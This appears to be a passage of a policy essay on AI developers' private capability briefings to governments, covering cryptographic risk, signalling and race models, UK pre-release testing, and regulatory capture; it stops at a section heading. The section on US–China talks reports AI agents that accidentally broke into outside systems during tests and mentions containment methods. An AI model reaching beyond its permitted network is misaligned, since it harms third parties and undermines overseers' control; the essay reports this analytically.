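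Waiting harmed organisations that could have upgraded sooner, and the extent of the harm depends on three periods of time. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test: data are at risk if the time they must stay secret plus the time needed to replace the encryption is longer than the time until an attack becomes practical. This is because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. The NSA warned in December that adversaries were already recording such traffic.

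Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 4 years to replace its encryption. If an attack becomes practical in 12 years, the records the hospital sends in the last two years before it finishes are exposed. A warning that arrives six months late adds another six months of exposed records. If the attack is 20 years away, the same delay exposes no records. The hospital therefore needs to know roughly how far away the attack is, and the developers and the NSA had the best evidence of that.

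The delay could also have led organisations to buy the wrong equipment. In its December guidance, the NSA warned that buyers who neglected quantum-resistant protection could face lasting vulnerabilities and have to replace costly hardware. Anyone who bought equipment between the summer and December faced the same risks. These buyers had heard public warnings about quantum computers, but might reasonably have thought the computers were too far off to affect their purchases.

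Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, could plan with full knowledge of their findings. They brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. They have not disclosed when they decided this. In the joint statement, they defended their research partly by saying that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act", but most defenders could not act until someone told them about the danger.

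Whether the secrecy lasted too long depends on dates that the companies have withheld. According to VandeHei, the summer reports were about unexpectedly fast progress. The weaknesses themselves may have been found later, perhaps only weeks before the warning. The companies' phrase "in recent months" fits either an earlier or a later discovery. The government also needed time to check the results and write guidance, and the NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected.

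On the available evidence, there is a strong case for hiding the methods but a weaker one for hiding the danger. The December warning named no affected algorithm and described no method, so the agencies could have issued something similar as soon as they were confident in the findings. An earlier warning would have alerted rivals sooner, which is a real drawback. But the remedy was already public, and thousands of organisations could have started using it without learning anything about the attack.

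A vague warning also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. Wheatley reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. By Saturday, a US official had told Axios that "Bank accounts are not being drained." An earlier warning might have caused the same alarm in August.

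Anthropic's other discovery, an attack on the post-quantum standards, suggests that outside review could reduce that alarm. Outside cryptographers had seen the attack, so independent experts could tell the public that it was impractical. That attack was also much safer to publish because it had no practical consequences for today's systems. A developer could have a dangerous result checked without publishing it, by letting a small group of outside cryptographers examine it in confidence and announce only how urgent the upgrade is.

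### Why a briefing conveys less than it seems to

Even the NSA may have learned less from the private reports than their content suggests. A developer that briefs an agency wants something from it, and the agency knows this. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem as an informed sender advising a receiver who then has to act. The sender's choice of message doesn't directly affect its own payoff, and the receiver can't check whether the message is true.

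This numerical example of the model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a real developer's bias. Suppose an AI system's capability is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The developer knows the number. The agency wants to act on the true value, while the developer wants it to act on the true value plus a bias, *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the agency's action and the one that side wants.

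Suppose *b* is 0.05, so the developer wants the agency to overestimate the model's capability by 0.05. If the agency believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a capability of 0.40 would claim 0.45. The agency would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would then claim 0.50, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. Broad ranges can still be informative because claiming a range above the true one raises the agency's estimate by a large step, which may leave it further from the developer's target than the honest answer would.

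The boundaries between these ranges follow from one condition: a developer exactly on a boundary must find the two neighbouring messages equally good. An agency that hears a range acts on its midpoint. If the lower range has length *L*<sub>1</sub> and the upper range has length *L*<sub>2</sub>, the midpoints lie *L*<sub>1</sub>/2 below the boundary and *L*<sub>2</sub>/2 above it. The developer's target lies *b* above the boundary, and it is equally far from both midpoints only if

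*L*<sub>2</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub> = 4*b*.

With a bias of 0.05, each range must therefore be 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three ranges of lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4 fill the scale when *x* is about 0.13, which puts the cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth range would not fit, because the four lengths would add up to more than 1 even if *x* were zero. So the agency can tell at most three messages apart, however much material the developer presents. It may learn less, since the model also allows outcomes with fewer messages, including one in which the agency ignores the developer.

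The larger the bias, the less a briefing can convey. At a bias of 0.1, it can convey only two distinct messages, with the cut point at 0.3. At 0.25, the second range would have to be longer than the first by the full length of the scale, leaving nothing for the first, so the briefing conveys no information.

A developer gains by overstating what its model can do if it wants to sell the model to the agency, and by understating it if it fears a delayed release. The fear of delay reverses the bias and mirrors the cut points, which move to about 0.53 and 0.87.

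| Message | Developer that wants a sale | Developer that fears delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Low capability" | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.53 |
| "Medium capability" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| "High capability" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

A developer's claim is vague when it serves the developer's interest and much more precise when it goes against that interest. A developer that wants to sell to the agency uses "high capability" for more than half the scale, and one that fears delay uses "low capability" just as broadly. The model assumes that the agency knows whether the developer wants to overstate or understate capability, but a real developer may want both a contract and a quick release. An agency that misjudged which motive was stronger could hear "medium capability" and act on an estimate of 0.30 when the right one was 0.70.

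All of this can happen without the developer lying. Knowingly making a false statement to federal officials about something important is a crime in the United States, but "highly capable" is true of both 0.5 and 0.95. The developer is vague because it has no reason to be more exact, or because the agency would not believe a more exact claim.

The companies said that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, which could mean a month's use of a large data centre or more computing power than anyone will own for decades. The NSA should have discounted the claim if the companies wanted to impress it, but given it more weight if they expected officials to stop the research, since making the claim would then have been against their interests. Reuters' source described Anthropic's researchers as extremely frustrated by the pause, which suggests that the company had something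 to lose by reporting, though it may not have foreseen the pause when it made its first report.

The public had a similar problem in December with the message that there was no immediate threat. The companies and the government all had an interest in calm, so under the model their reassurance would count as vague even if it was true. The agencies were not a fully independent source, since the NSA and its partners had made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The companies' decision to replace their own encryption within months was probably better evidence, because it took money and effort.

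### Evidence that the agency can check

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the agency's inability to check what it hears. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) studied senders who can prove their claims, and who may stay silent but can't fake the evidence. Under certain conditions, these senders can't hide information by staying silent, and all of it comes out.

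Suppose that developers fear delay and that each can prove its model's exact capability at no cost. If all of them stay silent, the agency assumes an average capability of 0.5, so every developer whose model is below 0.5 gains by proving it. Once they do, silence implies a capability between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so developers below 0.75 disclose theirs too. The average among those still silent keeps rising until only the most capable model remains undisclosed, and the agency can identify that one by its developer's silence.

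Mathematical discoveries are well suited to this kind of proof. If a company gives the NSA a new cryptographic attack, the agency's mathematicians can check the argument and try it on small keys. An estimate of the computing power needed to break full-sized keys is harder to confirm, but they can check some of the steps behind it. The public can't check any of this, so a discovery the NSA has strong evidence for can still be an unsupported claim to everyone else. For other capabilities, outside testing can provide some of the missing proof.

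The process breaks down if the agency can't tell whether a developer has any evidence, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A developer with an alarming result can then stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

Suppose a developer fears delay, and there is a three-in-four chance that it has tested its model. In Dye's model, a developer that has tested reveals any result below about 0.67 and hides anything higher. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have no result, and another quarter because they are hiding one. The average capability is 0.5 in the first group and 0.83 in the second, so an agency that can't tell the groups apart estimates 0.67 for every silent developer's model. A developer with a higher result therefore does better by staying silent. These numbers are also only an illustration, but in this example the agency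 misses the highest results, which are the ones it most needs to see.

The reported pause in research could make this problem worse. A company that officials have asked to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption can easily explain why it reports none. If the chance that a developer has evidence falls from three in four to one in two, the level above which it hides results drops from 0.67 to 0.59, so it hides more of them. A company that had quietly continued the research would have another reason to stay silent, because reporting a discovery would reveal that it had ignored the request. The "first look" rule that the NSA is considering would require companies to hand over significant findings, but the agency would still need a way to know that a finding existed.

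## Effects on competition between states

Foreign governments also learn late about unreleased American models, and some have competing AI programmes. A privileged briefing could make that rivalry more dangerous if officials respond by hurrying, or less dangerous if they use the warning to repair their defences. Mathematical models of technology races help show when each outcome is likely, although none was designed to study briefings.

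### The argument that briefings feed a race

The argument has four premises:

1. Officials who hear what a new model can do come to believe that a decisive advantage over other states is near.
2. They can't verify how far foreign developers have got, so they assume that a rival is close behind.
3. They therefore exploit the lead or hoard it, when they could be helping others to fix the weaknesses.
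4. Rival states notice and speed up their own work.

The first premise is plausible for a signals intelligence agency. In 2026 developers reportedly told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and few discoveries would be more valuable to an agency that breaks codes. But the belief could be mistaken, because a developer that wants a contract has a reason to exaggerate. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) warned that giving in to unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger.

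Their history of the missile race of the 1950s supports the second premise. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned that the estimate was wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American total had passed 1,000 by 1965.

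The evidence for the third premise is mixed. The NSA reportedly used Mythos Preview for offensive operations, but it also used an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in American classified systems, and in December it publicly urged faster encryption upgrades. An agency can do all of this at once, so the effect on the race depends on how many flaws it keeps for its own use. The NSA has not published that number.

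States can respond only to rivals' advances that they know about. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, publicly, and the United States then prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy helped to avoid a race because neighbours did not know how far behind they were.

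A rumour of a rival's breakthrough can be enough to make an AI company start work on the same problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. A government that hears of a secret American discovery might react the same way, but this premise is based on earlier races and the behaviour of companies, not on a documented foreign response to an AI briefing.

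### The case for early warning

Early briefings may also ease competition between states by strengthening their defences. An agency that hears about a new attack can start repairing its country's systems before anyone else can use it, and each repair makes the same attack less useful to a rival. A state with sound defences also has less reason to fear falling behind.

Governments also need to know about a dangerous ability before they can stop it from spreading. After the private reports on encryption, the NSA asked American developers to pause the research, rather than do more of it, as officials trying to win a race at any cost would have asked.

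US policy also became more cautious in the weeks after Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May testing agreements as a sharp change from an approach that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. The public also knew about the model by then, so the private briefings may not have caused the change. But the episode counts against the idea that officials who learn about a powerful model will simply race harder.

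Early knowledge could also help governments negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its real figures. They also think a leading state could agree to share technology with weaker states that agree not to race. A government can't offer such a deal without knowing what its own developers have.

A confidential warning may provoke rivals less than a public one. Ding models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn people who would protect against it. The warning proves the danger is real, but it also suggests the laboratory is advanced, so a competitor may speed up. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most if competitors speed up, so it keeps quiet more often than others do.

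In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches somewhat fewer defenders. A public report is worth 4 units to the laboratory and a confidential one 3.75, but an advanced laboratory loses 3 units if the rival speeds up in response. Advanced laboratories therefore start to switch to the confidential channel once the chance of that response exceeds 0.25/3, or about 8%. If the rival sped up more often, no advanced laboratory would warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. The rate therefore settles at about 8%. Laboratories also report more dangers in total, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

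The result favours private briefings, but in the model the rival is another company, and the people who receive the confidential warning about a flaw use it only for defence and don't leak it. A signals agency might leak the warning or keep the flaw for an attack.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

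A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/2. Winning is worth *s*, its safety level, so it gains *εs*/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of disaster of *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/2. Since *s* is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

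If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e* + 1), which here is *x*/2. Weak teams choose less safety because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The more capable team still wins, and the average risk is (*e* + 1)<sup>2</sup>/(3*µ*<sup>2</sup>), which here is 4/12, or about 33%.

If both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, only the gap in capability matters. The weaker team is willing to give up all its safety, so the leader can stay ahead only by limiting its own safety level to the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formula for the average risk simplifies to (3*µe* − *e*<sup>2</sup>)/(3*µ*<sup>2</sup>), or 5/12, about 42%.

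Full knowledge makes some races more dangerous and others safer. Suppose the leading team's capability is 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk, whoever its opponent is. If it also knows that the other team's capability is 1.3, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If it knows that the other team's capability is 0.3, it can choose complete safety.

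The balance between these effects depends partly on how hostile the competitors are to each other. The table gives the risk of disaster for the example above and for a less hostile pair whose capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

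In both cases, teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, which is the paper's best-known result. But once the less hostile teams know their own capabilities, they are safer if they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues note this and suggest that teams share more information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

### When the leader can lose

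In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If two states have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

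In both papers, states are at least as safe when none knows any state's capability as when each knows only its own. The papers differ on whether states that know their own capability should also know each other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this added knowledge makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this stops being true when decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, at which point a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

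When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning. Two states that know they are evenly matched therefore quickly become more careful as *m* falls. States that know only their own position change more slowly, because a weak state still fears that its opponent is strong and keeps taking risks.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. The United States spent heavily on developing one and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

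A capability briefing could also convince officials who had thought of AI progress as a gamble that more computing power will reliably produce a breakthrough. In the model, a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, whatever the states know about each other.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, finds that if a technology stays dangerous even after a firm stops improving it, a high but constant danger won't stop the race. Firms already in severe danger race for longer because they have little left to protect. They hold back only if they expect the next step to add to the danger. If governments behave the same way, briefing them on how much danger the next model would add could do more good than describing the danger they already face.

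### A briefing that only one state hears

Both race papers treat the two sides alike. For example, either both sides know their own capability or neither does, whereas a privileged briefing informs only one side. The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to this case with the same numbers as before, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

In this example, two states start with no information and choose full safety. State A then learns its own capability, *x*, from a briefing. State B doesn't know about the briefing and stays at full safety, so B's score is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If A chooses a safety level of *s*, it wins with probability (*x* − *s* + 1)/2, and its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s* + 1)/2. A's best choice is (*x* + 1)/2, up to a maximum of 1, so it chooses less than full safety only if its capability is below the average of 1. Averaged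 over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 1/24, or about 4%.

If B finds out that A has had a briefing, but still knows neither A's capability nor its own, it expects A to take risks in some cases. B therefore lowers its own safety to about 0.93, A adjusts in turn, and the total risk reaches about 8%. If B then also learns its own capability, the total risk returns to 33%, as in the original model.

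In this example, a secret briefing does little harm by itself, and most of the danger comes once both states know where they stand. But if the rival government already knows its own developers' progress, the briefing is the last step needed to reach that point, and the risk rises from 8% to 33% if the rival is aware of the briefing.

The example also casts doubt on the first premise of the arms-race argument, because a state that learns it is strong becomes more careful, while one that learns it is weak takes risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experimental result consistent with this. An impressive briefing should therefore calm officials unless they also believe that a rival is close behind, which they can't learn from the briefing.

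Several of the assumptions fit real briefings poorly:

- The models treat a state and its developers as one team. In reality the developer already knows its own model, and the briefing informs only the government, which can then offer money, impose restrictions or buy the product.
- Capability is fixed, so officials can't respond to good news by paying for more computing power.
- There is one race with one winner. Hacking ability improves from model to model, and rivals tend to catch up.
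- The information is accurate, whereas a developer chooses what to include in a briefing.
- A disaster hurts everyone equally. If an agency keeps a software flaw secret, the harm may fall mostly on foreign hospitals and companies.

The percentages are therefore not a forecast. The more useful lesson is that a briefing's effect depends on how hostile the other state is, how close it is and whether it finds out. By those standards, a friendly state that is not racing is the safest to tell.

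### Britain loses and regains early access

In September 2026 the United States kept new models from its closest intelligence partner. Britain's AISI had tested leading models before release since 2023. On 9 September Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given AISI its newest model. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

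When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

The likely reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official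 confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official justified this by saying "they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had been applied more loosely before, since AISI had early access to both Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

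Anthropic's response to the White House's request is clearer than OpenAI's. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 supports that, but the reports don't date the request, so it may not have come first. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI. The reports establish that the White House made the same request of OpenAI, but not that OpenAI complied. Each company declined to comment to at least one outlet.

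The Trump administration soon reversed the restriction, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, says that developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the public learned of the reversal, as it had of the request, from the press.

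*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes for the reversal. The Telegraph also reported that the restored access covers Google DeepMind, which the September reports did not mention. The reversal lets developers share models with AISI, but they are still not obliged to.

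For about a month, American agencies could examine new models that British testers could not. Securing American systems first makes sense if a model can find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and AISI cannot warn them about a model it has not seen. The delay also kept AISI, which had published the most detailed results of any government tester, from publishing results on these models during that time.

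The race models offer little support for the restriction, since sharing is safest between friendly states, such as Britain and the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in developing the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain and not Germany. The better argument for withholding a model from an ally is that each additional holder gives spies another target.

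### The risk of theft

Each agency briefed on a secret gives foreign spies another place to steal it from. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing a secret to a foreign intelligence service in a given year. If four agencies also receive the secret and each has the same independent chance of losing it, the chance that at least one of the five loses it that year is about 23%. Agencies may guard secrets better than companies do, but they also attract more determined spies.

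The developer may well be the easiest target for a country trying to steal a model. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from British testers removes one target, but such a country could still steal the model from the developer.

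A rival that steals briefing slides learns that a capability is possible and roughly which research directions to pursue, while one that steals the trained parameters gets the capability itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a historical estimate that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project probably shortened the Soviet bomb programme by a year or two.

Stolen knowledge can also change how a weaker state behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use risky technologies, finds that if competitors are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is one way to catch up, but a state that steals the technology may lack the leader's experience of handling it safely.

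Agencies have lost such secrets before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had reportedly come from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Microsoft Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly used for years before Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the tools were published, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

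### What Chinese developers must tell their government

American officials can begin to judge how much Beijing knows about its own companies' models by reading published Chinese law. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithms with the authorities. During inspections, officials can require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work.

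These filings differ from an American capability briefing in two ways. The assessments deal mostly with forbidden content, such as text that threatens the state's authority, and much less with a model's hacking ability. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the mainland public, so a Chinese developer would not have to file anything under these rules about a powerful model it used only internally.

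China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. An intelligence agency could use the law to ask a developer about an unreleased model, and the developer could not tell the public. China's 2021 rules on reporting software flaws place the duty to report on the maker of the faulty product. So if a Chinese developer's model finds a flaw in another company's software, the rules encourage the developer to report it but do not clearly require this.

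The laws establish what Chinese officials can demand from developers, but they are not evidence of what any developer has told them. An American official should probably still assume that the Chinese state can learn what it wants to know about a Chinese model. In the race model, a known American briefing adds most to the danger when the rival is informed, as China would be under this assumption.

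### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's access to it. In 2026 the two governments agreed on a further AI dialogue and a channel for incidents.

An incident channel is for reporting what a model has already done. It is useful because AI agents can break into outside systems by accident, as several did during tests in the summer of 2026. If an American agent got into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A quick message from Washington saying it was an accident could help, but a state that had launched a real attack would also have a reason to say that. The message would therefore need evidence that Chinese experts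 could check, such as records of the agent's actions.

Sharing capability figures through the dialogue would be riskier. The race models suggest that sharing would help if one country were far ahead, because both could then be more careful. If the two were almost level in a decisive race, seeing the figures could lead each to cut corners. Neither government can be sure which situation it is in before it sees the other's figures, and each would have reasons to misstate its own, as Khrushchev did.

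The two countries could more safely exchange methods for preventing accidents, such as ways to isolate a model during a test or to notice when an agent leaves its permitted network. These methods reveal little about how powerful a model is, and they make both countries' tests safer. American officials would still need to check what they could share, since some of the best lessons may come from incidents that developers reported in confidence.

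## Regulatory capture and the agencies' conflicts of interest

Officials who receive privileged briefings from AI developers may also write the rules for those developers. Critics of the 2026 US framework for reviewing frontier models fear that this closeness lets the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The NSA has its own conflict of interest because it uses the kind of model whose release it helps to control. Limits on lobbying could reduce the companies' influence, but they would not stop an agency from favouring its own operations.

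### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry that wins a subsidy has to share it with every new firm the money attracts, so established firms often prefer rules that keep newcomers out. They may also seek limits on rival products. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

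Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers came to identify the article with the idea. He also encouraged researchers to infer a rule's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug testing rules, which may well protect patients but whose cost large companies can bear much more easily than small ones.

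Carpenter and Moss therefore count a case as capture only if the industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should provide:

- an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

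They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common error. They also distinguish "weak" capture, in which industry influence makes a rule less useful but still better for the public than no rule, from "strong" capture, in which the public would do better to abolish or replace the rule.

### Influence through information

A company can influence officials by giving them only facts. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply it have their own interests at stake. It considers capture more likely when technology changes fast, when companies know more than their regulators, and when a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

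A privileged briefing adds to the problem because nobody else is there to disagree. The developer chooses which danger to describe, and officials may then write a rule about that danger and neglect others. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, the subject of Anthropic's briefings that spring. The danger was real and Britain's AISI had measured it independently, so this match is not evidence of capture. But officials who had heard as much about biological weapons might have written a broader order.

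Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. Stigler, by contrast, was mostly concerned about rules that keep competitors out.

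Fifteen of the 17 experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Nine pointed to companies' control of information, which is the channel most similar to a privileged briefing. Seven thought officials might defer to the industry because of its prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These counts measure how many experts in a small group raised each concern, not how often each channel changed a policy.

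*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence in news coverage of large international AI events and identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares AI companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a reasonable source for public campaigns, but they reveal much less about what a company tells an intelligence agency in private.

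### Who had a say in the 2026 framework

The White House consulted some developers before President Trump signed the order. On 19 May, its Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which cites The Information. Reflection AI is a start-up that set out to build open-weight models, so the early talks were not limited to the largest companies or to developers of closed models.

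Reports conflict on what the leading developers saw before the White House presented the finished framework on 4 August. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Axios also reported that the three gave feedback on a draft, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that they submitted their edits jointly. But shortly before the meeting, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework".

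A later report may explain the difference. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the final version in August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The three developers could therefore have edited a draft in July without seeing the final text until the meeting. Semafor's sources may also have been unaware of the draft.

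Accounts also differ on who attended the August meeting. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies attended, but Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some small companies therefore probably heard the final terms, although only the three large developers are known to have edited the draft.

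The largest companies seem to have had the most say in the AI consultation. Stigler would have expected small firms to do better, because he thought they had more weight in politics than in the market. He found that in 1959 the smallest American oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

### What smaller and open-weight developers fear

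A developer that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around a government review, while others must guess. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) treats this as a competitive advantage for the companies that officials briefed. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a related worry that companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

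Open-weight developers have a different problem, because the framework exempts their models. The exemption saves them time and money, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A cautious hospital choosing between two equally safe security tools may prefer one built on a government-reviewed model to one built on an open-weight model, and the open-weight developer would have no way to offer the same reassurance.

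In September, more than two dozen organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, raised this concern with President Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the use of those companies' models. The signatories rarely agree on technology policy, so their agreement is notable. But they were warning about what secrecy could cause, and offered no evidence that it had already done so.

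### Does the framework pass the test for capture?

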